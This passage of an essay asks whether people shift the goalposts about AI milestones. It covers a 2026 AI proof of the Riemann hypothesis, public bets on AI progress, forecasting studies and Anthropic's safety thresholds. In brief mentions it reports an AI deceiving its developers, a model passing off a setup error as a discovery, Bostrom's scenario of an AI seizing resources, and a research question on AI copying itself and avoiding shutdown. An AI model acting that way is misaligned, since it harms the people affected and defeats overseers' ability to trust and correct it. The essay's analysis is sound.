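After the proof, Yudkowsky wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was the challenge "most often named in advance as a warning sign", and that for three decades it had been the obvious early warning of dangerously advanced AI.

The evidence for this is thin. Sutherland's remark fits, but it is only two years old. Häggström, who agrees with Yudkowsky, meant to add a 2019 essay by Scott Alexander as a second example, but he acknowledges that when he looked it up, he found it was about P versus NP. His mistake shows why dated texts matter here, since people can easily misremember a famous problem as the one everybody was talking about once it has been solved.

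Many people did treat the hypothesis as the hardest thing an AI might one day do. The title of the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *OK Google, Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* assumes that readers will see it that way. But this makes the hypothesis a measure of ability rather than a warning. An older link between the hypothesis and AI danger may be part of what Yudkowsky had in mind. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "Riemann hypothesis catastrophe", in which an AI turns the solar system into computing hardware to work on the problem. In that story, people carelessly give a dangerous AI the hypothesis as its goal. The danger comes from how the AI pursues the goal, and would exist even if the AI never found a proof.

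Checking Yudkowsky's claim properly would require searching texts from before November 2026 and counting how often people named each problem as a danger sign. The Riemann hypothesis might well come first among mathematical problems, simply because it was the most famous. It seems unlikely that people named it more often than, say, an AI deceiving its developers, but Yudkowsky may have meant only mathematics.

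His other point, which does not depend on the count, was that before the proof people could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. The worry was fair, because anyone who looks only at solved problems will overestimate what AI can do. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's October release covered 372 of about 4,000 problems the company had given its model, or roughly 9%. People had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test before an AI solved it, so it is better evidence than a problem that became well known only afterward. Some caution is still needed, because people had also named P versus NP, which is still open.

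### "Easier than expected"

One response to the proof was that the problem may have been easier than expected, since AI solved it sooner than expected. That may be true, but AI may also have been better than expected, and the early date is consistent with either explanation. A person who infers from the proof alone that the problem was easy is counting the pass twice and needs separate evidence.

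Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof would run to more than 250,000 pages. According to Landymore, he then admitted that he was joking, gave the real figure as 60,000, and added that most of it was probably unnecessary. If he is right, the problem has a simpler solution than 17 million lines of code suggest. But a short proof can be very hard to find, and mathematicians had been looking for a proof for 167 years.

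Claude also had a head start. The hypothesis, in its original form, says that certain zeros of a function all lie on a single line. The quasi-Riemann result established that they are at most 3/8 away from it. Aaronson notes that this already had most of the consequences for number theory that a full proof would have. Alpöge's own timeline begins with one of OpenAI's October 6 results and ends 41 days later, on November 16, with a proof of a more general hypothesis. So the remaining task was probably easier by October than it had been in September. But AI had also produced the head start. The mathematician Tim Santens wrote in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought quasi-Riemann was "complete science fiction".

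Alpöge's help is a better reason to give Claude less credit. In his letter announcing the proof, he says he steered the work toward combining two ideas that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". A skeptic can fairly say the proof does not show that an AI could have produced it alone.

Nate Soares accepted that the problem might have been easier than expected, but said people should then worry that much more efficient AI algorithms will also be easier to find than expected. This is a good reply to anyone who finds the revision comforting. If experts misjudged the most closely studied problem in mathematics by a decade or more, their sense of what is hard is unreliable, and they have less reason to be confident that AI research will stay hard. But they may not have misjudged AI research in the same direction, since some problems turn out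 to be harder than they look.

### The count of resolved problems

A more specific version of the "easy problems" idea was that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. This was a natural view in the summer of 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that, within eight days in July, people announced that the 30-year-old Dinitz–Garg–Goemans conjecture and the 153-year-old Maxwell conjecture were both false. One exception is enough to disprove a general claim, and a machine might find it by trying a huge number of candidates. Proving the claim requires covering every case at once, which usually takes an idea. If AI had mostly been finding exceptions, its success would look more like Deep Blue's.

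The LessWrong user djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, tested this in December by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many had been resolved. Among the 300 most discussed problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of those by human mathematicians over the past decade. Leech and colleagues had found that 78 of the 372 results (21%) in OpenAI's October release were counterexamples. The two counts probably overlap a good deal, but neither supports the claim.

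People who believed this revision should now drop it. They did nothing wrong by proposing it, though, because it made a testable prediction, unlike most explanations of AI's success.

The count by djbinder also bears on whether the Riemann hypothesis was unexpectedly easy. Of the 100 most discussed problems, AI and people using it had resolved 32 in six months, more than mathematicians resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. One famous problem might turn out to be easy, but it would be strange for nearly a third of them to be resolved in the same half-year, just as AI systems were improving, unless that improvement was the main cause.

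### "Real creativity means asking the question"

Less than a week after the proof, a fellow researcher told Häggström at a social gathering that AI is incapable of genuine creativity, and that this is why no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström called this moving the goalposts.

He may be right, but to prove it he would have to show that the colleague had once treated solving such problems as a sign of creativity, and he does not say so. If the colleague had always cared about questions and not answers, he did not have to change his standard after the proof. Others had drawn this distinction earlier. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, the AI researcher Noam Brown pointed out in August that AI was not posing new conjectures.

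Häggström's better objection is that AI could not have met the standard yet. A question takes many years to become as prestigious as the Riemann hypothesis, while mathematicians try to answer it and find out what depends on it. By his estimate, the best models have been able to do independent mathematical research for less than a year. The history of the hypothesis supports him. In the 1859 paper, which Aaronson quotes, Riemann called it "very probable" and wrote that he had put aside the search for a proof after some "fleeting vain attempts", because he did not need one for his immediate purpose. A reader in 1859 could hardly have known that this was the most important open question in mathematics.

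The colleague could fix this by choosing a test that does not take decades. Mathematicians could read new conjectures by people and by AI, without knowing which were which, and say which they would want to work on. An AI might fail this test, which would give him some evidence.

There is already evidence against the broader claim that AI is never creative. The mathematician Roman Sauer recognized an unusual technique of his own in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative". The technique was Sauer's, but the model found new uses for it, which mathematicians generally consider creative when people do it.

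### A proof that nobody has understood

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede make the most serious attempt to argue that the proof falls short. They argue that proofs have to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, a person who proved a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true and could pass them on. Other mathematicians could then, at least in principle, check the proof themselves without having to trust anyone. A formal proof, in which every step is explicit, is easier to check mechanically, but people may not be able to learn anything from it.

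This would be a convenient thing to discover in November 2026, so the first of the five checks for telling revision from goalpost shifting matters a great deal here. That check is whether the standard existed before the machine passed, and this one existed long before.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any map so that no two neighboring regions match. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases and had a computer check them, which took more than 1,000 hours. No person could realistically check all the cases by hand. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that proofs have to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can read through all of the proof, and that people who accepted this one were changing the meaning of "proof". Another philosopher, Paul Teller, answered that surveying is only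 how people check a proof and not part of what makes it one. In 2005 Georges Gonthier formalized the argument so that a computer could check all of it. This removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem's truth but did not make the proof easier to understand.

William Thurston, one of the leading geometers of his time, wrote in 1994 that the controversy mainly reflected a desire to understand a proof, in addition to knowing that the theorem is true, rather than doubt. *The fall of the theorem economy*, an April essay by Bessis (2026), opens with another line of Thurston's: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston died in 2012, so he could not have written either statement to explain away Claude's work.

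Mathematicians also applied the standard to AI before the proof. Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* reports that several participants at a Harvard workshop in October 2024 agreed that they did not care whether a person or a computer solved their favorite problem, because they just wanted to read the proof. Emily Riehl told Science Friday that an oracle that only sorted true theorems from false ones would not satisfy mathematicians.

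De Toffoli herself held the view years earlier. The introduction to the 2026 article describes the article's proposal as "a radical new definition", but in *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021) she had already described proof as tailored to human beings and not reducible to deduction from axioms, and had required proofs to be shareable. Duede's record is more complicated, because in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) he and Kevin Davey argued that people can get genuine mathematical knowledge from an opaque AI if a suitable proof checker is attached, even when no human could survey the proof. That fairly describes what happened with Claude and Lean. Duede can consistently call the proof disappointing, but it would be much harder for him to say that nobody yet knows whether the Riemann hypothesis is true.

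The other checks give a more mixed result. De Toffoli and Duede have independent evidence of the flaw they describe, since anyone can see that 17 million lines of code are unreadable. But this flaw in the proof does not show that Claude found the proof by narrow means, and Alpöge's letter suggests that it did not. He explains that the argument descends from a method Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler relative of the hypothesis, and describes a suggestion of Claude's that he expected would make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Alpöge works for the company that made Claude, so he is not an impartial judge, but at least some of the proof's ideas are evidently the kind that one mathematician can explain to another.

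Critics could complain that Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was unreadable only once there was a proof, so it is more useful to ask whether they are equally strict with people. About a hundred mathematicians wrote the proof that classifies the finite simple groups, a basic kind of algebraic object. It fills more than 10,000 pages, and very few people have ever understood all of it. Critics who accept it as a proof need to explain why Claude's is different. They might answer that mathematicians understood each part of the classification when they wrote it. That is a real difference, but it would shrink if specialists began to work through Claude's proof in pieces.

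An AI could meet the standard. Alpöge expects others to simplify the proof enormously, perhaps right away, while Aaronson thinks mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. An AI might also write the explanation. The risk is that nobody has agreed on what counts as understanding. Boston Review surveyed philosophers' recent definitions of mathematical understanding and found that no two meant the same thing. Four months before the proof, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gave a usable definition in Fortune (2026). In his view, people understand a result once they have absorbed the idea behind it well enough to work the result out again on their own. If number theorists can do that after reading an AI's explanation, De Toffoli and Duede should accept that the triumph is no longer empty.

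They describe 2026 as a "dizzying sequence of AI-generated breakthroughs" and concede that mathematicians widely regard formal proof as the gold standard. They think the flood of AI-written formal proofs may lead mathematicians to articulate a new ideal. They openly present AI as a reason to revise what people want from a proof.

This is a legitimate revision as an argument about the purpose of mathematics, and for De Toffoli it is hardly a revision. But it fails as a reason to think less of what AI can do, because people who doubted that an AI could settle the Riemann hypothesis were not generally doubting that it could explain the answer well. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematician Kit Yates (2026) simply accepted the result as the moment when people realized that AI had overtaken them at perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

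### Does the proof support the danger?

In 2024, Sutherland said he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. He has since rebuilt Claude's proof on his own computer and put the chance that anything was "fishy" at approximately zero, according to Faisal (2026), in *Independent Mathematicians Say Claude's Riemann Proof Is 'Almost Certainly True'*. His 2024 remark sounds half-joking, and it would be unfair to treat it as a theory. But taken literally, it linked such a proof to dangers far worse than unemployment, so it is reasonable to ask whether he still makes that link.

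No catastrophe followed in the first two weeks. Mowshowitz headed part of his post "Being Alive Should Not Much Reassure You". The lack of an immediate disaster is indeed only weak evidence against the people who had warned of danger, because hardly any of them had predicted one so soon.

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", which he thinks includes making better AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. That uranium is not weapons-grade, but the same process may soon produce some that is.

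With uranium, physicists know that the same machines can go from 15% to 90%, and that most of the work is done by the time they reach 15%. People disagree about whether mathematics and AI research are related in this way. A model can use Lean to check quickly and cheaply whether a step is valid. An experiment in AI research may take weeks on expensive hardware, and its result can mislead, as when GPT-6 Astra presented a mistake in its own setup as a discovery. But Häggström points out that AI has made tremendous advances over the past year in software engineering and cybersecurity, which both have much in common with AI research. Anthropic has not released the model that helped to prove the hypothesis, so the weaknesses of public models may be poor evidence of its own.

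The proof can raise a person's estimate of the risk of catastrophe without being evidence about every step that leads to one. Suppose that before November someone gave a 10% chance that AI would take over most AI research within two years, and a 20% chance that this would end in catastrophe if it happened, for a risk of 2% by this route. Suppose they also thought a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 was ten times as likely if AI was about to take over AI research as if it was not. After the proof, the 10% should rise to about 53%, and the risk to about 11%. The 20% stays the same, because a proof in number theory is no evidence about what goals a more powerful AI would have or whether people could control it. If they had thought the proof was only twice as likely, the risk would rise from 2% to less than 4%.

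So the proof supports the claim by people who warn about AI that it is improving faster than expected, and indirectly supports their claim that it may soon speed up its own development. It doesn't support their claim that the resulting AI would be hostile or impossible to control. Those who present the proof as confirming the whole argument are raising the milestone's significance after it was passed. Skeptics usually lower it, and either change needs the same justification.

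It is hard to say whether Yudkowsky has revised anything without an earlier text in which he said what a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would mean. His present claim is testable in principle, but he says only that the threat may come in the "unpredictably immediate future", which fits almost any date. Häggström is more specific. He expects that "within months" the best AI systems will be good enough at AI research to start a cycle of self-improvement. If they have not done so by the end of 2027, he should admit that the proof was a weaker sign than he thought.

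## Bets, forecasts and written thresholds

When Häggström expects something "within months", he leaves room to argue about when he would be wrong. A bet leaves less room, because the two sides choose the test, the deadline and often a judge before they know the result. Since 2022, AI skeptics, AI promoters and people who warn about AI have made several such bets. A bet can settle whether an AI passed the test, but people who accept the result can still disagree about what it means.

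### Alexander's bet on image generation

In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that image models would learn to follow complicated instructions within three years. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 had just come out, and it tended to draw the right objects in the wrong arrangement. Researchers call the missing ability *compositionality*, which roughly means combining parts correctly into a whole. Vitor thought it required "an actual internal world model" and said that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", or about as hard as building general intelligence.

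Alexander gives the terms of his bet in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would make ten images for each of five prompts, one of which asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. Alexander would win if, for three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was right in every detail. The blogger Gwern would judge if the bettors disagreed.

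After three months Alexander announced victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, because he thought Google's Imagen had succeeded on three prompts. Despite the agreed terms, readers disputed the result, and Edwin Chen of the data-labeling company Surge AI asked his professional raters to check the images. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. The bell on a llama's tail looked more like a globe, and a basketball that should have been red was closer to orange. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

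In January 2024, Chen's team gave DALL-E 3 two out of five. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had put the chance of a win that year at 90%, and some traders on another market were furious with Chen. They had been forecasting both how good the models would become and how strict he would be.

OpenAI's GPT-4o got all five right in June 2025, and Gwern ruled for Alexander. Alexander then conceded that the judges had been right about the earlier models, which he now thought had sometimes succeeded by coincidence. Because the terms were written down, other people could show that he had claimed victory too early.

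In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won but objected to his description of the bet as one on whether AI would "master image compositionality". The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, or a developer could have trained a model specifically to handle them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters, including a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row.

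Marcus is right that three prompts out of five is a much lower bar than mastery. Alexander and Vitor could have answered the worry about training data by keeping the prompts secret until the last day. But memorized prompts are unlikely to explain all the improvement, since Marcus also found that GPT-4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball, which DALL-E 2 would probably have mixed up.

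Marcus had nothing to retract, because he had thought the bet was stupid from the start. Vitor's view that drawing such scenes requires general intelligence is harder to defend, because it implies that GPT-4o had general intelligence, and hardly anyone thinks it did. Vitor could reply that five prompts do not amount to "truly solving" the problem, but then the bet never tested the claim that led to it.

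Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. When Alexander turned down a similar offer in 2022, he published forecasts that were closer to what they actually disagreed about. On Astral Codex Ten, he gave a 66% chance that before 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning, and perhaps beat a ten-year-old. He gave only a 40% chance that AGI would need no further paradigm shift. A forecaster who separates these two claims can be wrong about one without treating the other as settled.

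### Conceding before the deadline

After ChatGPT got a D on his fall 2022 labor economics midterm, the economist Bryan Caplan bet against AI with Matthew Barnett, who was then researching AI trends at Epoch AI. In *AI Bet*, Caplan estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver. By January 30, 2029, he must give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade its answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets A's on at least five.

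Three months later, GPT-4 took the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed and scored 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In the Bet On It post *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan writes that he first suspected his own blog post about the exam had ended up in the training data, though friends told him it had not. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* describes how he then gave the model an exam from a course he had never taught before, so no earlier version existed. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, and Caplan called it "the real deal".

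Someone who suspects a narrow solution should do what Caplan did. He had a motive to believe in one, but he worked out what would happen if the suspicion were true and accepted the answer. He changed his mind about GPT-4 without giving up his rule about new technologies, which had always allowed for a few exceptions. Barnett was cautious too, and in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* gave GPT-4 an A on the original exam but was not yet sure that it could win the bet.

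Barnett had also bet in the other direction. He and Tamay Besiroglu, later his co-founder at Mechanize, offered even odds that no more than one of several advances would happen by the start of 2026. According to *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, these included a score above 80% on every task in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a training run on hardware worth $1 billion. In a comment on the question, one of the two said he expected to lose. He admitted that his timelines had been too long and that he had chosen the milestones carelessly, without noticing that existing trends already suggested he would lose.

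By March 2025 Besiroglu was betting on fast progress. He staked $250 against the mathematician Daniel Litt's $750 that by 2030 an AI would be able to write, on its own, a number theory paper as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field. Litt, the skeptic, was also to judge the papers, which left him free to apply a strict standard.

Litt instead conceded less than 18 months later, although no AI had yet met the condition. In Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, an interview from August 2026, he said he expected one to meet it very soon. He had been wrong about the speed of progress and about what such a paper would show. He had imagined that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them, but now thought the models' best work covered only "a fairly small sliver of what mathematicians do". They still lacked many human skills,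 but compensated with abilities no human has, such as knowing almost the whole literature.

Litt's revision is legitimate, even though he lowered the significance of a milestone just as AI was about to reach it. He paid for his mistake, said which belief had been wrong, and replaced it with a claim that others can check against the kinds of mathematics the models can do. He also did not present the gap as permanent, saying that models might be able to write any *Annals* paper within a year.

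### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected AI to develop more gradually, looked for a near-term question they disagreed on. They settled on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for high school students, by 2025. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) gives Christiano's probability as below 8% and Yudkowsky's as above 16%. Christiano put the chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem below 4%.

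Yudkowsky and Christiano staked "epistemic credit" instead of money. Yudkowsky gave a 16% probability to an AI winning gold, and Christiano gave 8%. If an AI won, an observer who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much, and each doubling counts as one bit of credit. If no AI won, the observer should trust Christiano only about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky (92% against 84%), which is about an eighth of a bit. A commenter thought that a doubling was far too much for one question that neither man had studied closely. Christiano largely agreed, and wrote that it would be reasonable not to update much.

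The terms left unclear whether the AI had to be built before the contest. Christiano meant that it did, while Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". Traders on Manifold argued about whether a new model could qualify by solving an old contest's problems. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano wrote under *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he would concede if an AI built before July 15 solved enough problems completely, within the 4.5 hours allowed each day, and if nobody had picked the best of a hundred attempts. He added that public progress in AI mathematics had already been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

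In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 and missing problem 6. OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits and without tools or internet access, according to an announcement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The results appear to satisfy both men's wording, so the difference in terms did not affect the outcome, and Yudkowsky had made the better forecast.

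This bet is unusual because Christiano also wrote down how a loss would change his forecast. In 2022 he said that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so he was treating an AI gold as twice as likely if such AI arrives by 2040 as if it does not. He also said he would update less if the AI won without being able to solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. Anyone could cite these statements against him if he now claimed that the medal meant nothing, and he could cite them himself if a critic demanded that he adopt Yudkowsky's whole outlook.

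Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) played down the result, arguing that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve and that the sixth was far beyond anything AI had solved. Epoch had warned in advance, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, that a gold could mean very different things depending on the problems, so the argument looks less like a convenient discovery. But the warning only partly covers the later verdict. Language models won both golds, and the earlier essay took a medal for a language model as a sign of improvement. Its example of a medal that might show nothing was one for AlphaProof, a specialized Google system.

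### Marcus, Musk and Brundage

In May 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI by 2029 was more likely than not. Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that he was wrong, and within hours other people had raised the offer to $500,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) publicized the offer in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*. Musk did not accept, which Marcus thought "tells you a lot".

It tells us less than he suggests. People decline bets for many reasons, as Alexander's refusal showed. The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* also asks what such a bet is worth when people keep moving the goalposts and disputing the terms. But this offer included concrete tests, such as whether an AI could work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, and Musk could have asked for different ones.

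Musk later guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*, Marcus offered another bet, which an investor proposed raising to $10 million. The review *2025 in AI predictions* grades Musk's forecast "mostly false", but adds that AI's uneven abilities make the forecast hard to judge.

Marcus found a willing opponent in Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. On December 30, 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks, which fall into three groups:

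- Four that ordinary adults might manage, such as following a new film or novel, or learning almost any new video game within hours.
- Two that need expert skill, such as writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who isn't an expert.
- Four at the limit of human ability, including Pulitzer-caliber books, Oscar-caliber screenplays and Nobel-caliber discoveries, all "with little or no human involvement".

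Brundage wins if AI can do eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice, but if Brundage loses, he has to give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage should be at least 91% confident of winning (20,000 / 22,000), but forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance in a January 2025 snapshot. The stakes are lower than they look, though, because both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charity.

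Most usefully, Marcus and Brundage agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, so neither can easily say afterward that the tasks were beside the point. But they have had to revise the list. They specified that the obituaries in one task must match the length and quality of those in The New York Times. After Litt raised concerns about the task of turning published proofs into computer-checkable form, they narrowed it to papers that rely on mathematics already in formal libraries and required a perfect score on 20 of them. These changes were sensible, and they are much less suspicious than they would be if made after a machine had tried the tasks.

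In December 2026 the bet is still open, with about a year left. GPT-6.2's success on ARC-AGI-3 suggests progress on learning new games, and the large volume of machine-checked mathematics suggests progress on formalizing proofs. But ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games, and the bet's criterion is "almost any new video game". The judges have broad discretion and may take months to decide. They will also have to decide what counts as Pulitzer-caliber, so they will face much of the argument that the bet was supposed to prevent.

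The bet helps in judging Marcus's reaction to the Riemann hypothesis result. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, because a brilliant mathematician had guided the work. He had written the requirement of little or no human involvement into the bet almost two years earlier, so he did not invent it in response to this result. One achievement would also fall far short of the eight that the bet requires.

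Marcus's comparison of the proof with Deep Blue's victory is weaker, because Claude, unlike Deep Blue, also writes software and answers questions about almost anything. He points out that the proof depended on Lean and its large library of formal mathematics, which have few equivalents in biology or business. That is a good reason to doubt that progress in those fields will be as fast, but it doesn't show that the model is narrow, because it concerns how easily people can check the results.

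### What forecasters agree on

Bets between two people can't show whether a whole group has learned anything. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, has tried to find out with larger samples.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its 169 participants, who included 80 experts and 89 *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%, a gap that barely narrowed over months of argument.

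The institute checked the short-range forecasts in 2025, after 38 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. On average, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win IMO gold by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, close to Christiano's figure. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

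The institute found no link between how accurate participants had been on the short-range questions and how much AI risk they expected, so the results don't establish that the people who worried about AI were right. Superforecasters should now expect faster progress. How much more danger they should expect depends on how far their low risk estimates relied on an expectation of slow progress, which can't be determined from the accuracy check.

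In 2023 the institute ran a smaller project in which 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical of the danger, spent eight weeks looking for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that neither group moved much toward the other. The median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% in the worried group and 0.12% among the skeptics.

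The participants looked for questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A crux has to be uncertain as well as important, because a dramatic event that nobody expects is unlikely to settle a disagreement. Taking both into account, the researchers expected this question to narrow the gap by about one percentage point out of 20, or 5%.

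Answering one of the best questions they could find would therefore probably leave about 95% of the disagreement in place. This weakens the hope that clearer milestones will end the dispute, although 22 people are a small sample and several questions together might do better than one. It also makes persistent disagreement less suspicious. A danger skeptic who said in 2023 that a certain finding would move them from 0.1% to 1% is not shifting the goalposts by being at 1% after the finding arrives.

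### Anthropic's safety thresholds

AI companies have also written standards in advance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets levels of dangerous ability and lists the protections the company must have once a model reaches them. Such a threshold is like a bet, except that one side, the company, writes the terms, judges whether they have been met and may change them later.

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it calls AI Safety Level 3, which include security measures against theft of the model. The company said it had not established that the model was dangerous enough to require these protections, but could no longer rule it out. Eight days before the release, it had narrowed the security requirement, which no longer had to protect against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a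 trained model.

Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, accused Anthropic of quietly lowering its standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. Anthropic replied that its protections still covered basic insider threats and that it considered sophisticated insiders outside the scope of this level. It promised to strengthen its defenses against them as it prepared for the next level.

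That answer explains why a company might want the narrower standard, but not why Anthropic adopted it eight days before announcing that it had met the standard. If Anthropic had learned that insiders were less of a threat than it had thought, it could have published the evidence. If it had found that it could not stop them in time, it should have said that it was releasing the model under weaker security than it had promised. To its credit, Anthropic published the amended policy before the announcement. Greenblatt could compare the two versions only because both were specific and in writing.

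The dispute in November 2026 concerned a different threshold, for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold applies if the company either observes or expects such a speed-up. On November 5, METR published an assessment based on internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report had understated the acceleration.

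Five days later, in a filing for investors, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

Declaring a threshold met before the evidence requires it is cautious, and it protects Anthropic from the charge of waiting too long for proof. The wording also let the company accept the threshold without accepting that its current models had already met it. They may not have, since METR's estimate covered only well-specified tasks, and Epoch's trials suggest that models are much worse at research that needs judgment. But outsiders cannot check an expectation the way they can check an observation, and Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Investors may also see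 a warning about accelerating research as good news about the company.

Anthropic could make the claim easier to test by stating what evidence would show that the threshold has been met, and by when it expects to see that evidence. The result would still measure only the speed of AI research. A danger skeptic can accept that Anthropic has crossed its threshold and still think that people will control the resulting systems, and a warner who disagrees needs separate evidence about control.

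## Experiments on how people change their standards

People put bets and thresholds in writing so that nobody can change the standard after seeing the result. Psychologists have tested whether committing in advance works, though with job applicants rather than AI. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen described three studies of hiring for jobs that people associate with one sex. In one of them, applicants for police chief were either streetwise or well educated. Participants credited men and women with the same strengths, but they changed their idea of the job so that whatever strengths a male applicant had became what a police chief needed. When participants had to commit to their criteria before learning the applicant's sex, the discrimination disappeared.

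Someone who wants people to stay ahead of machines could do the same thing. If machines calculate well but converse badly, that person can decide that intelligence is mainly about conversation, and later change their mind if machines learn to converse. Someone promoting AI could define AGI as whatever current models do best. Writing the standard down early removes both opportunities.

But committing to a standard in advance protects people only from bias, and the standard may still be a bad test. Uhlmann and Cohen's participants had some idea of what police work involves, while the people who made chess a milestone knew little about how a machine might come to play it well. If Hofstadter had promised in 1979 to accept any chess champion as generally intelligent, keeping that promise in 1997 would have meant wrongly calling Deep Blue generally intelligent.

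### Reading about AI

Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin, then both at Stanford, studied reactions to AI itself. They became interested when the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players and people discussing it kept turning to what AI still couldn't do. In 2023 they published five studies with a total of 5,111 participants.

The researchers started with a list of 20 human attributes. They thought people shared ten of these with AI, such as using language, using logic and recognizing faces. They considered the other ten distinctively human, such as having a sense of humor, being moral and feeling love. According to *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023), they checked the list by asking 200 people how capable humans and AI were on each attribute. As expected, the respondents saw a small gap between humans and AI on the shared attributes and a large one on the others. They also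 rated humans as more capable on all 20, even "doing computations", so some of them may not have clearly understood what computers can do.

In the main experiment, about 800 people read either an article called "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or one about the remarkable attributes of trees. They then rated how essential each of the 20 attributes is to being human. Those who read about AI gave the distinctively human attributes higher ratings. Santoro and Monin called this the "AI Effect", but the older use of that term concerns what counts as intelligence.

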